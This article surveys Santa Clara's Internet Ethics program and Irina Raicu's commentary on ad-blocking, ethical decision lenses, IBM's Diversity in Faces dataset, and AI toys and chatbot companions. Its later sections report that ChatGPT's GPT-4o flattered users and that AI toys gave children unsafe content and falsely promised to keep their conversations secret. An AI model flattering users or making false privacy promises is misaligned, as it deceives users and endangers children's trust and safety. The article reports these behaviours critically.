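# The Markkula Center's Internet Ethics Program and Irina Raicu's Commentary on AI

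## The program, its director and its method

The Internet Ethics program is part of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. Applied ethics uses moral reasoning to decide what to do in concrete situations, and the center's staff apply it to medicine, business, government, journalism and several other fields. Irina Raicu, a lawyer by training, directs the Internet Ethics program and writes most of its blog, *Internet Ethics: Views from Silicon Valley*. The program's early work was mainly about online privacy and the conduct of internet companies, but much of its recent work is about artificial intelligence.

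The university launched the parent center in 1986 with seed money from Linda and Mike Markkula. Mike Markkula, then chairman of Apple Computer, worried that America was producing a generation of "ethical agnostics", according to Green, DeCosse and colleagues in *A University Applied Ethics Center* (2020). The Internet Ethics program began in 2012 with gifts from Noel Perry and the Markkula Foundation, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *History*. In June 2014, the journalist Mary Bruno called the program three years old in Cascade PBS's *Who's responsible for tech industry ethics?*, which would put its start in 2011. But Green and colleagues, a group of center staff that includes Raicu, also give 2012, so the later date is very probably right.

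In February 2018 the center added a second, related program, on technology ethics. Brian Green led it, and it covered AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and efforts to slow aging (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *Center Launches Technology Ethics Program*, 2018). The two programs are separate but cooperate closely, and they overlap on AI and cybersecurity. However, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Internet Ethics Resources* places work on catastrophic risk in Green's program.

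The Internet Ethics program's first large product was a free module in software engineering ethics for engineering students, which the center developed with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara, and published in July 2013. Privacy experts were then calling for "privacy by design", meaning that developers should build privacy into a product from the start. Raicu and her colleagues reasoned that software engineers would have to do this, but they found engineers' ethics training thin. Cascade PBS reported that most of it covered hardware failures such as the space shuttle Challenger and the Ford Pinto. The module takes up one to three meetings of an ordinary programming course, and the engineering professor leads the discussion. In one of its cases, a bank's software glitch loses the deposit that a father has sent to hold his daughter's college place, and she does not start that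 fall.

Twenty-one colleges and universities were using the program's teaching materials by mid-2014. By 2020, more than 140 instructors at universities in over twenty countries had received permission to use the module, and Vallor had written two more, on data ethics and cybersecurity ethics. These numbers measure adoption. It is much harder to find out whether the students went on to write different software.

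The program also publishes short case studies for classroom use and helps run the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *IT, Ethics, and Law Lecture Series*, which began in 2005, before the program itself. Guests have included ProPublica reporter Julia Angwin, who spoke in 2016 on sentencing by algorithm, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, whom Raicu interviewed in February 2026. Raicu wrote *Ethics in Technology Practice*, a set of workshop materials for technology companies, with Vallor and Green, and was the lead organizer of a 2024 conference on AI and the environment. She and other staff have also helped companies develop their policies on responsible technology and AI. Outsiders cannot easily judge the work with companies, because non-disclosure agreements protect the names of several firms that have used the workshop materials.

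Raicu holds a law degree from Santa Clara, two degrees in English and a professional certification in information privacy. She belonged to the first working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with academic and civil-society groups. She was also in the first cohort of San José's privacy task force, which advises the city on its digital privacy policies. As a former member, she told Vice for *The Capital of Silicon Valley Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts* that such groups cannot replace well-funded privacy and cybersecurity teams. Raicu's family came to the United States as refugees when she was a teenager. Her biography from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *Irina Raicu*, links that background to her interest in the internet as a tool with worldwide ethical consequences. Her blog essays carry the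 note "Views are her own".

### Internet ethics before AI

In *What is Internet Ethics?*, Raicu defines the field as the analysis of the internet's role in helping or hampering what philosophers call the good life: the life people want for themselves and their society, and the kind of people they want to be. This definition covers problems that involve no misconduct online. One of her examples is a student who sits in a car outside a McDonald's because there is no usable connection at home. Her other topics include surveillance by companies and governments, net neutrality (the principle that network operators should not favor some content over other content), and the use of large data sets, which seem more objective than they are, to decide who gets bail, a job or insurance.

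Her essay *The Ethics of Ad-Blocking*, published by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics around 2015, is a good example of this earlier work. Raicu cites figures showing that the number of people in the United States using ad blockers, programs that stop advertisements from loading in a browser, had grown by 48 percent in a year, to 45 million a month. Publishers called this theft and argued that readers accept an implied contract to see ads in exchange for free articles.

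Raicu thought that most of the press coverage had misdescribed why readers block ads. Reporters cited annoyance and slow pages but said little about two weightier reasons, one of which is tracking. A site can show an advertisement without following the reader across the web, so readers can object to tracking without objecting to advertising. In a survey by the companies PageFair and Adobe, people who did not yet block ads said that misuse of their personal information was the main thing that would make them start. Raicu granted that it was uncertain what the respondents meant, though they were plainly not talking about slow pages.

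The other reason is "malvertising", the use of ads to deliver malicious software. Raicu connected it to tracking because criminals can use an ad network, as shops do, to target people with a certain browser, operating system and location. She noted that her source for this link was a sponsored article in *Wired*, which is a reason for some caution. Digiday's *What would Kant do?* gives separate evidence of the danger, describing an attack that July in which hackers used Yahoo's ad network to infect millions of visitors.

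Raicu also acknowledged two objections to ad-blocking. Small publishers suffer for practices they barely control, and the tools block harmless ads along with harmful ones. She stopped short of a general defense of ad-blocking, arguing that any debate about its ethics misleads unless it first deals with the ethics of the advertising system that provoked it. Still, she doubted that readers should keep bearing the risks until better tools arrived. She had told another reporter that if malvertising kept growing, people might come to have a duty to install blockers to protect others as well as themselves.

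Raicu put it more strongly to Digiday, calling ad-blocking "a defensive move" and saying it seems wrong to call it unethical when the practice that prompts it is unethical too. This argument works well against publishers whose pages track and infect, but it is weaker against those whose pages do neither, because the same software blocks ads on both. Another objection draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow. If everyone blocked ads, many free sites could not survive. The computer scientist Sara Baase replied that readers have no obligation to keep a business model alive. In *(When) Is Adblocking Wrong?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas later examined three objections, based on property, complicity and free-riding. He concluded that they plausibly show some ad-blocking is wrong but do not support a blanket prohibition. That seems about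 right, and it leaves honest small publishers with a better complaint than Raicu's remark allows.

### The Framework for Ethical Decision-Making

Raicu names no method in the ad-blocking essay, but the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has published one, *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. Manuel Velasquez, the center's founding director, began the framework in the center's first years, and the staff have revised it several times. The current version, from November 2021, sets out five steps and lists Raicu among its contributors.

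1. Identify the ethical issues. Could the decision harm someone, or benefit people unevenly? Is more at stake than law or efficiency?
2. Get the facts. The user works out what is known and unknown, who the stakeholders are (anyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they use the product), whether anyone has consulted them, and what the options are.
3. Evaluate the options through six ethical lenses. A lens is one moral approach, which helps the user notice issues that other approaches miss.
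4. Choose an option and test it. One test is to imagine explaining the choice to a respected person or a public audience. The user also plans how to carry the choice out with care for everyone it affects.
5. Implement the decision, then look back at how it turned out and what needs following up.

The order is not strict. If a lens in the third step brings a forgotten group into view, the user goes back to the second. The lenses themselves are these:

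- Rights: people have a dignity that forbids others to treat them merely as means, and from it come claims to privacy, truth and free choice. Which option best respects the rights of everyone with a stake?
- Justice: each person should get what they are due, which means equal treatment by some defensible standard such as merit or need. Which option treats people fairly?
- Utilitarianism: the right action produces the greatest balance of good over harm. Which option does that for the most stakeholders?
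- The common good: everyone's life in a community depends on shared conditions, such as clean water, working courts and public schools. Which option serves the whole community and not only some of its members?
- Virtue: actions should express and strengthen good character, including honesty, courage and self-control. Which option fits the person I want to be?
- Care: moral decisions should respond to particular people in their actual circumstances and relationships. Which option takes proper account of the relationships, concerns and feelings of all stakeholders?

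The care lens is the newest of the six. Green and colleagues listed five lenses in 2020, as do the slides for the center's company workshops, Vallor, Green and Raicu's *Ethics in Tech Practice Workshop*. The sixth lens adds attention to dependence. Under the rights lens a person appears mainly as someone with claims, and under the utilitarian lens as one entry in a sum. The care lens directs the user to ask who relies on whom, and to listen to those people before deciding what is good for them. Some of this was already present, since the common good lens calls for compassion toward the vulnerable and compassion is on the list of virtues, but the new lens makes it harder to overlook.

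The lenses can conflict, as they do over ad-blocking. The rights lens brings up the reader's privacy, but also the publisher's claim to set terms for its own pages. The justice lens draws attention to the small site that suffers because of other companies' tracking. A utilitarian has to weigh safer browsing now against fewer free sites later, and the common good includes both secure networks and a working press. The Framework does not rank these considerations. Kwan, McLean and Raicu write in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"* that the Framework is not an "ethics algorithm", that no such thing exists, and that the balancing is up to the user. People may also disagree about what a single lens requires, for instance about which rights there are.

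How serious this limit is depends on what the method is for. Kwan and colleagues describe the goal as better-informed decisions that fit the user's own values and that the user is less likely to regret. Green and colleagues aim higher, holding that ethics has objectively right answers, or at least best possible ones, which bind people whatever they want. Raicu signed both texts, and they are compatible, since a question can have a right answer even if no procedure guarantees finding it. But if two careful users of the Framework reach opposite conclusions, it gives them no way to tell which of them went wrong. A user who wants a certain result can also complete every step while giving the most weight to the lens that supports it. Imagining a public audience and consulting stakeholders provide some protection, if the user takes them seriously.

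There is little evidence that the method improves decisions. The center's internship in health care ethics uses the Framework, and in 2014 a survey was sent to 137 of its former students. About 55 of them (40 percent) replied, and their answers suggested that they had become better at recognizing ethical dilemmas and more willing to speak up. These results are encouraging, but the respondents were judging themselves after a year of hospital placements, and the Framework was only one part of the course.

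### The AI Ethics Literacy list

The program's fullest inventory of AI issues is a web page from July 2025, Raicu and Vincent's *A Guide to AI Ethics Literacy*. It has a preface and nineteen entries, most of them with links to articles, cases and videos from the center:

- environmental impact, transparency, labor, socio-economic inequality and the ethics of deployment;
- social life with chatbots, moral deskilling (the loss of moral skills through lack of practice), anthropomorphism, and effects on the human spirit;
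- hallucinations and accuracy, bias, prediction, authenticity, and "AI slop", or mass-produced low-quality content;
- privacy, copyright and cybersecurity;
- consciousness or sentience, and "AGI and Superintelligence", meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in general.

Raicu and Vincent say the list's tone is cautionary because the companies that sell AI produce so much hype. They call the list incomplete and expect to update it.

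Loss of human control over advanced AI has no entry of its own among the nineteen. It would fit naturally under AGI and superintelligence, but in the July 2025 version that entry held only a note that links would follow. The gap does not show how Raicu rates the risk, because the entry on socio-economic inequality was equally empty, even though unequal access to the internet has been one of her subjects for years.

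## Training technologists with facial recognition cases

In *Rethinking Ethics Training in Silicon Valley*, published in *The Atlantic* in May 2017, Raicu made her main argument for teaching ethics to the people who build software. Some technologists were then uneasy about what their industry had done to democratic politics, and several had called for a code of ethics. Raicu (2017) welcomed a code as a start but said the industry needed more.

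She explained why a month later, in *Three Recent Calls for a Tech Code of Ethics*. Codes are often vague, so someone has to interpret them and apply them to a particular product. Professional bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery have long had codes, but many technologists are not members. Raicu also borrowed an idea from virtue ethics, that moral judgment weakens without exercise, like a muscle, so one university course would not be enough. She wanted ethics in the curriculum of every coding bootcamp, and perhaps in companies' orientation for new hires.

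Raicu's main example of the stakes was a randomized controlled trial on Facebook during the 2010 congressional elections, in which 61 million users received messages about political participation. The researchers reported in 2012 that the messages had directly influenced the voting of millions of people. Raicu argued that the industry therefore had fair warning from the study, years before the alarm of 2017, that tools for raising engagement also affect elections. The trial is good evidence that technologists have political power, but weaker evidence for training them, because the people who designed it obviously knew they were trying to influence voters.

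Raicu conceded that nothing can inoculate people against unethical decisions and that people may sometimes disagree about the right action. She expected only that trained technologists would think more carefully when good aims conflict and make choices closer to their own values.

### The workshop materials

In 2018 Raicu and two colleagues used a grant from the Omidyar Network's Tech and Society Solutions Lab to produce materials for the kind of training she had called for. *Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018) offers companies ten free documents. Some explain concepts, including the lenses and the Framework for Ethical Decision-Making. Others contain a total of seven case studies, with discussion questions. A third group, for use after the workshop, consists of a toolkit of seven habits for engineering teams, a sample design workflow and a list of best practices.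 There are also slides and a guide for the teacher, preferably an ethicist with experience in technical settings.

Vallor, Raicu and Green write in *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics* that a session should clear away misconceptions (such as equating ethics with legal compliance), make participants comfortable with the lenses, give them practice on a case, and let them discuss what helps or hinders ethical work in their own company. The three tried out some of the content in a workshop at X, the Alphabet research lab formerly called Google X. Raicu ran a similar exercise at the University of San Francisco in November 2019. She introduced the Framework, and the attendees then applied its lenses to a case together, according to the Markkula Center's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*.

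The materials compare ethical issues to birds, which are everywhere but hard to spot without practice, and easier to spot with a group. Vallor and colleagues write that good intentions will make little difference to a company's products unless the company also provides incentives, expertise and resources.

### Diversity in Faces

Raicu based her fullest facial recognition case on real events at IBM. *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* begins in January 2019, when the company announced Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations of one million photographs. IBM hoped it would help researchers make facial recognition fairer and more accurate.

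*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had documented the unfairness by testing three commercial systems on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst error rates for classifying gender were 35 percent for darker-skinned women, 12 percent for darker-skinned men, 7 percent for lighter-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. IBM's own product had the worst rate for every group except lighter-skinned men. Raicu introduces these figures in a sentence about identifying individuals, but the study tested gender classification, which is a different task.

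IBM's researchers blamed unbalanced training data. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) reported that in six of eight well-known face collections, more than 80 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned. The researchers thought age, gender and skin color were too crude to capture how faces differ, so they applied ten coding schemes, covering features such as the distances between parts of the face, symmetry, contrast and predicted age. They took the photographs from a public list of 100 million that researchers at Flickr and Yahoo had released in 2014. Flickr users had uploaded them under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work on stated terms.

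Early press coverage treated the dataset as progress. In March 2019, however, NBC News told some of the Flickr users what IBM had done with their pictures, and they were surprised and disconcerted. Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont, later found her own pictures in the dataset. She had uploaded a snapshot of an old friend's family eating ice cream, with two toddlers in it. West said in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all".

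IBM said that anyone could opt out at any time. To opt out, photographers had to email the company links to their pictures, but IBM gave them no way to find out which pictures it had used, so NBC News built a search tool. Even when a request succeeded, the pictures remained in the copies that IBM had already shared with researchers, and about 250 organizations had asked for access by then.

### The case through the lenses

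Raicu ends with questions about who the stakeholders are, how the project looks through each lens, and whether anyone can reconcile the conflicting values. She gives no verdict, so the answers that follow are one possible reading, not hers or the center's.

Through the justice lens, the project initially looks fair, because darker-skinned women suffered the most errors and better data might reduce the gap. But justice also covers who bears the burden of a remedy. A more varied collection needs more faces from the groups that existing systems serve worst, so the people IBM meant to help would also have to supply many of them.

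The project does worst on rights. A Creative Commons license gives a photographer's permission to reuse a picture, but the people in the pictures had not consented to anything, as Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) pointed out. West could license her snapshot, but she could not consent for her friend's toddlers to have a company measure their faces. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said the licenses are not a tool for protecting privacy. Merler and colleagues mention copyright and privacy rules in explaining their choice of source, which looks like the confusion of legality with ethics that the workshop materials warn about.

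A utilitarian would weigh a small harm to a great many people, most of whom would never hear of it, against a benefit that depended on what other researchers did with the annotations. Part of that benefit could also be had with less harm, since Buolamwini and Gebru had exposed the bias with 1,270 photographs of public officials. Merler and colleagues have the fair reply that a set of parliamentarians contains only adults. Training a system can also take far more images than testing one.

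The common good includes the stock of photographs that people share freely. In March 2019 the chip maker Nvidia, which had used 70,000 Flickr images in its own research, published advice for people who wanted to keep their pictures out of such work, which included making them private and changing the license. If many people did that, everyone would have fewer pictures to reuse. More accurate software also makes surveillance more effective. Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, says in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* that the technology is harmful when it is inaccurate and grows more oppressive as it improves.

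IBM's record on virtue is mixed. The researchers published their methods and admitted that Flickr's users were not a balanced sample. But although the company opened its announcement by asking readers whether they had ever been treated unfairly, it never asked the people in the photographs anything.

Raicu's 2020 questions predate the care lens, but the lens fits the case well. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that "party", "family" and "wedding" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the dataset. Many of the photos with these tags showed private occasions, and the people in them had trusted a friend or relative with the camera.

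Fairness and consent conflict only partly here, because developers can seek a varied group of willing subjects. Some teams have made datasets by photographing models. The best argument for IBM is that volunteers may differ from other people, so a strict consent rule could bring back some of the imbalance. That might justify a closed study without individual consent, but it does not justify irreversibly sharing the dataset with outside organizations before the people in it could find out. IBM should at least have notified the photographers and published a search tool first.

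### What happened to the dataset and the business

By January 2020, the apparent download link on IBM's website led only to a general page about trust in AI. Microsoft, Duke and Stanford had already taken down face datasets of their own. In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, IBM (2020) wrote to five members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software and that it opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The letter was about policing and racial justice and did not mention Diversity in Faces, so it is not evidence that the Flickr dispute caused the decision.

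In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that will match people's photographs against a database, first for immigration officials and later for the police. Wilding notes in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in 2020 IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the kind most likely to serve mass surveillance. IBM denied any conflict with its promise and said that the system could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. This defense is consistent with the wording of the 2020 letter, which referred to "general-purpose" facial recognition, but many readers must have expected more.

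Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM and four other companies in 2020 under a state law that requires consent to collect biometric information. The parties agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won, mainly because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois. Google settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* covers the history.

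Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) reports that Microsoft and Amazon both downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products work better for a more diverse public, and both decided not to use it. This detail from the lawsuits bears on the utilitarian question because it shows that the expected benefit did not occur at two of the largest companies that might have used the dataset, though IBM could not have known this in advance.

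### Facial recognition at a shelter

The workshop materials also contain a shorter case, in which nothing has been built yet. In Raicu (2018), *Facial Recognition Technology*, the reader works for a company that develops facial recognition software, and a colleague suggests that domestic violence shelters might want it. The software could check that people at the door are registered guests or staff, and might also help staff monitor and analyze behavior inside. Raicu asks whether the company should pursue the project at all, and then how it could do so ethically.

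Better training data would not settle this case. Even if the software made no mistakes, the shelter would hold a database of the faces of people in hiding, and a leak could help an abuser find them. A woman who arrived in the middle of the night would not be in the system yet. Her consent would mean little, since someone who needs a bed that night can hardly refuse a scan.

On the other hand, an intruder at a shelter could kill someone. A camera that looked only for known abusers would need their photographs and not the residents', and it seems easier to defend than the product the colleague proposes. Monitoring behavior is the hardest part to defend, because it would put people who have just escaped one person's control under constant observation. But shelter staff and former residents would know much more about this than a team of engineers, and Raicu's first discussion question is about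 whom to consult. A 2022 version, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Facial Recognition and Domestic Violence Centers*, adds care ethics to the lenses.

Raicu later gave similar advice about the technology in general. In an interview with Xiomara Quinonez, a student fellow at the center, she said people should ask when to use facial recognition instead of when not to, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to install it.

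### Ethics, power and ethics washing

A company could hold the workshop, discuss both cases well and still change nothing. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) explains how that might happen, drawing on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people, most of whom were responsible for ethics at large technology companies. These employees had to bring outside criticism into the company in a form it could accept. That meant working within three common beliefs: that the industry's talented people are the right ones to solve its problems, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solution. Ethics then tends to become a checklist or a way of reducing risk, and one interviewee remarked that it never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

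At worst, the result is ethics washing, the use of ethical language or programs to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that the appearance of effort sometimes matters more than results. Training also treats the individual engineer as the person who decides, so when something goes wrong, the company can blame that person and leave its own incentives unchanged.

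*Ethics in Technology Practice* is open to some of this criticism. Vallor and colleagues tell companies that a good ethical reputation helps attract and keep talent, which is an appeal to the market. But they also list concentrated power and faith in technical fixes among their concerns, and insist that leaders must reward ethical work.

Other critics say the real issue is power. IBM chose the photographs, the purpose and the terms of removal, and all West could do was send an email. A better-trained researcher at IBM might have noticed the problem, but West would still have had no say in the outcome. Raicu offered a partial answer in her *Atlantic* essay, which quoted the technologist Maciej Ceglowski's claim that employee pressure is the only effective way to influence technology companies, because engineers are hard to hire and slow to replace. If Ceglowski was right, training reaches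 the people who can apply that pressure, though they can do so only while engineers are scarce.

Raicu and Kwan answered the critics in September 2023 in *When It's About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics*. They argue that the slogan "it's not about ethics, it's about power" rests on a misunderstanding of ethics, since applied ethics covers who should have what power and which uses of it are legitimate. In their view, people who say the issue is really justice either leave out other concerns, such as harm and character, or stretch "justice" until it means the same as "ethics". They also argue that human rights law does not specify what to do when two rights conflict. They accept that some companies have used a thin kind of ethics to avoid regulation, but reply that criticizing this is itself ethical reasoning and that society will always need both ethics and law.

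This seems right as a point about what the word "ethics" means. One can make West's complaint using the rights and justice lenses, without a separate theory of power. But the stronger criticism is about institutions, and Raicu and Kwan say little about it. They hope for respectful debate that leads to a workable consensus, but West was never part of the debate. They also don't explain how ethical analysis can restrain a company that pays for it and is free to ignore it. A right that a court can enforce is a better restraint, although the Illinois plaintiffs got rather little from theirs.

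### Evidence on training

It is also unclear how much ethics training changes what technologists do. In her June 2017 post, Raicu mentions experiments in which "moral reminders" led people to make more ethical decisions, at least about cheating. These results may not carry over to product design. People tempted to cheat already know that cheating is wrong, whereas the IBM researchers apparently meant well and either missed the problem of consent or took it for a legal one. A reminder does little for someone who hasn't noticed the issue, so most of the training's benefit would have to come from the practice in spotting issues.

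Neither the *Atlantic* essay nor the announcement of the workshop materials compares trained teams with untrained ones. Metcalf and colleagues did not test training either, and they thought it too early to know whether ethics work inside companies would make those companies more ethical. A convincing study would follow similar teams with and without training and count how often they did things like ask for consent, delay a launch or drop a feature. It would need access to internal records, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to release.

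## Talking toys and chatbot companions

Raicu began posting about talking toys in October 2015, a month before Mattel was due to release Hello Barbie, a doll that could hold a conversation. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the recording went to ToyTalk, a San Francisco company whose software supplied the reply. Parents could listen to the recordings through an app and share them on Facebook or YouTube. ToyTalk stored the recordings for two years after the family last used the doll or the account.

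Raicu's *Et tu, Barbie?* begins with an imagined girl, alone in her room, who says something mean to the doll to find out how it will answer. Her mother later plays the recording and asks her why she was mean. Raicu thought the underlying issue was control. Mattel, ToyTalk, parents, hackers and courts might all get hold of the conversation, and the child has no say in it. Raicu asked how children develop autonomy if even well-meaning adults listen in when the children think they are alone. One of her colleagues, who remembered having to talk for her own doll, worried that a doll that supplies its own lines leaves less for a child to imagine.

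Raicu's teaching case *The "Goodbye Fears Monster"*, from January 2016, describes a fictional company developing a furry toy that asks children at bedtime what frightens them and then pretends to eat the fears. The toy sends recordings to the parents' phones and to child psychology researchers, and the company plans to give free toys to children in homeless shelters. Raicu leaves readers to judge the ethics. Parents have a good reason to listen, since they might well learn of a fear that their child would never mention, but the toy could comfort the child just as well without recording anything. The shelter plan looks worse than the rest because those families already have the least privacy and would find it hard to turn down a free toy.

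Raicu also discussed trust in *On Internet-Connected Toys and Human Flourishing* (2017), writing that a child who learns that a doll has passed on a conversation may feel betrayed. The post describes an exercise from a graduate software engineering class, in which Raicu asked students to invent the most privacy-invasive device they could. Her questions included where the device would be located, who could see the data and how long the company would keep it. Almost every group answered "forever" to the last question. The class then went through the same questions for Hello Barbie.

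In the same post she quoted Vallor's remark that software is "a moving ethical target", since an update can make a harmless product harmful. A lack of updates can be just as bad. In *Speaking Ill of the Discontinued* (2018), Raicu pointed out that Hello Barbie dolls stayed in children's bedrooms after Mattel discontinued them in 2017 and ToyTalk stopped maintaining the app. She also discussed CloudPets, connected soft toys whose maker left more than two million voice recordings of children and parents in an exposed database. Thieves took the database and held it for ransom more than once. Unlike most of the dangers in the early posts, this one had already happened. When Raicu collected the posts for the 2020 holidays in *Ethical Issues and the Internet of Toys*, New York State was already issuing consumer alerts about the security of such toys.

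### What open-ended chatbots added

Hello Barbie chose from a fixed set of lines, so a family that did not celebrate Christmas could use the app to delete the Christmas ones. A toy built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, composes its replies during the conversation, so neither the parents nor the manufacturer can read them in advance.

Raicu returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, which drew on press coverage and the annual toy safety report of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. PIRG's researchers found that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the same models as adult chatbots, which the developers do not recommend for children. One AI teddy bear could discuss topics unsuitable for a child. Its maker pulled it from sale after the publicity and brought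 it back a week later, citing "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules. That was very little time to find out what an open-ended system will tell a four-year-old, though it may have been long enough to tighten a filter.

The privacy problem had also changed. At least one toy assured testers that it wouldn't "tell anyone else" what they said, although the company's policy apparently allowed sharing conversation data with other firms. The girl in Raicu's 2015 story assumed that she was alone, whereas a child with this toy would hear a false promise. The model may have produced that promise in answer to a question about secrets, without anyone at the company writing or approving it.

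NBC News tested a plush toy that appeared near the top of Amazon's results for inexpensive AI toys. When testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". NBC also reported that the toy sometimes indicated that its programming reflected Chinese Communist Party values. The repeated answer on Taiwan is good evidence of what a child would hear, but the toymaker may not have chosen it, and a chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence of what its makers intended. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes toys from the brand Miiloo that run on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and scold children who ask why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh.

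Raicu wrote that the issues with AI toys "are not new" but matter more now that chatbots are so common. This is true of privacy, security and the effects on play, but it understates how much the toys' speech has changed. In 2015 a worried parent could ask to see the script of what a toy would say, which is no longer possible when a chatbot generates the replies.

### How bad are the toys, and what are they good for?

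In January 2026 the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of three popular AI toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) that used accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27 percent of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. The assessment advises against AI toys for children five and under and urges caution up to age 12.

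The 27 percent is a share of test outputs. Some of the testing used set questions, including ones on sensitive topics, so the figure does not estimate what a child would hear in ordinary use. In Common Sense Media's own poll, only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. The organization concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents think. It may be right, since a third of these parents were unsure what the toy had said. However, the 4 percent is a share of families who noticed a problem, so it is not directly comparable to the 27 percent.

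Its findings on attachment depend less on the choice of questions. The toys remember conversations and use the child's name, and their makers present them as friends. Some companies advertise an always-available companion but limit free use to 30 hours a month, which gives parents a reason to subscribe once their child is attached. Only 22 percent of parents in the poll wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56 percent explicitly did not.

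The testers found some benefits. The toys could spark a child's curiosity, work the child's name and interests into a story, and handle simple requests for a joke or a song. The toys also usually objected to obvious stereotypes. According to Spichak, some educators told University of Cambridge researchers that the interactivity might help children, though they worried about children forming a relationship with the toy. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who works on early language development, cited studies in which children anxious about reading found it easier to read with a social robot, but she said they still have to learn to read in front of people.

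The Cambridge team watched 14 children and their parents play with an AI toy called Gabbo. The toy could not always tell parent from child, which made playing together difficult. When a child told it to go to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to keep to the guidelines. The study was too small to show how such toys affect development, and the team found only seven earlier studies, all from before the spread of large language models. So there is hardly any evidence of lasting harm or benefit. For the youngest children, the cautious advice still seems right, because the loss of privacy is certain and a parent with a book can provide most of the benefits. A reading aid for anxious eight-year-olds might be worth having, but it would be a much narrower product than a toy best friend.

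### The friction argument

Common Sense Media also warns that an always-agreeable toy can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. Raicu had made a similar argument about chatbots in general a few weeks earlier, in *The Flip Side of Interacting for too Long With a Chatbot?* Her topic was friction, meaning the misunderstandings, adjustments and compromises of dealing with another person.

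Raicu starts with the anger of ChatGPT users in 2025, when OpenAI replaced a model they liked with GPT-5. Some grieved for what they considered their "only friend", and the company brought the old model back for a time. (The essay calls this model GPT-4, but a remark it quotes from OpenAI's chief executive makes clear that it was GPT-4o.) Many others had found GPT-4o annoyingly sycophantic. Raicu asks whether a chatbot that flattered less would be a better friend, and cites the philosopher Michael Meyer, who holds that a true friend is a kind of mirror that helps people see and become their better selves. He thinks chatbots cannot do this, at least for now.

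Raicu argues that chatbots can distort people's understanding of all human relationships, including the shallow ones that make up much of daily life. People learn about others and themselves by getting through rough spots in relationships, and chatbots offer relationships without them. Someone who spends long enough with a chatbot may therefore come to expect from people an ease that only a machine can provide. Her argument is close to the virtue lens, since it treats patience and tact as skills that need practice.

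Raicu's remedy is partner dancing, especially in classes where people switch partners every few minutes. In Silicon Valley, a learner will dance with people from many countries, of different ages, sizes and skill levels. Each pair has to work out how long the steps should be and how fast to turn, and neither partner can enjoy the dance without the other. They miss signals and step on each other's toes. They also have to look at a face and touch another person, whereas chatbots "don't sway or sweat". She concedes that the experience is not always good, that not everyone can dance, and that other activities teach the same thing.

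Raicu had earlier objected to using ChatGPT to write personal messages, telling *The New York Times* that the right words depend on who is talking to whom and that recipients may wonder who they are really dealing with. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes the article in *How AI Chatbots are Helping Some People Have Hard Conversations*. In another earlier interview, which the center excerpted as *Our Bots, Ourselves*, she called a chatbot copy of a person "a stagnant version of you" that either does not learn from others or learns in ways the person would not have.

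The dancing example explains very well what chatbots lack, but it does less to show that they take anything away. Someone who chats with a bot on Wednesday and goes to salsa class on Thursday still gets plenty of friction, and people don't generally think that novels make readers enjoy company less. Chatbots could distort expectations only if they replaced time with people or seemed so much like people that users carried habits over from one to the other. For a housebound or very anxious person, the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all.

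Making chatbots more disagreeable would probably not satisfy Raicu. The AI toys already misunderstand children constantly, but this doesn't teach the children to compromise, because a toy has no needs for them to adjust to.

### What the trials measured

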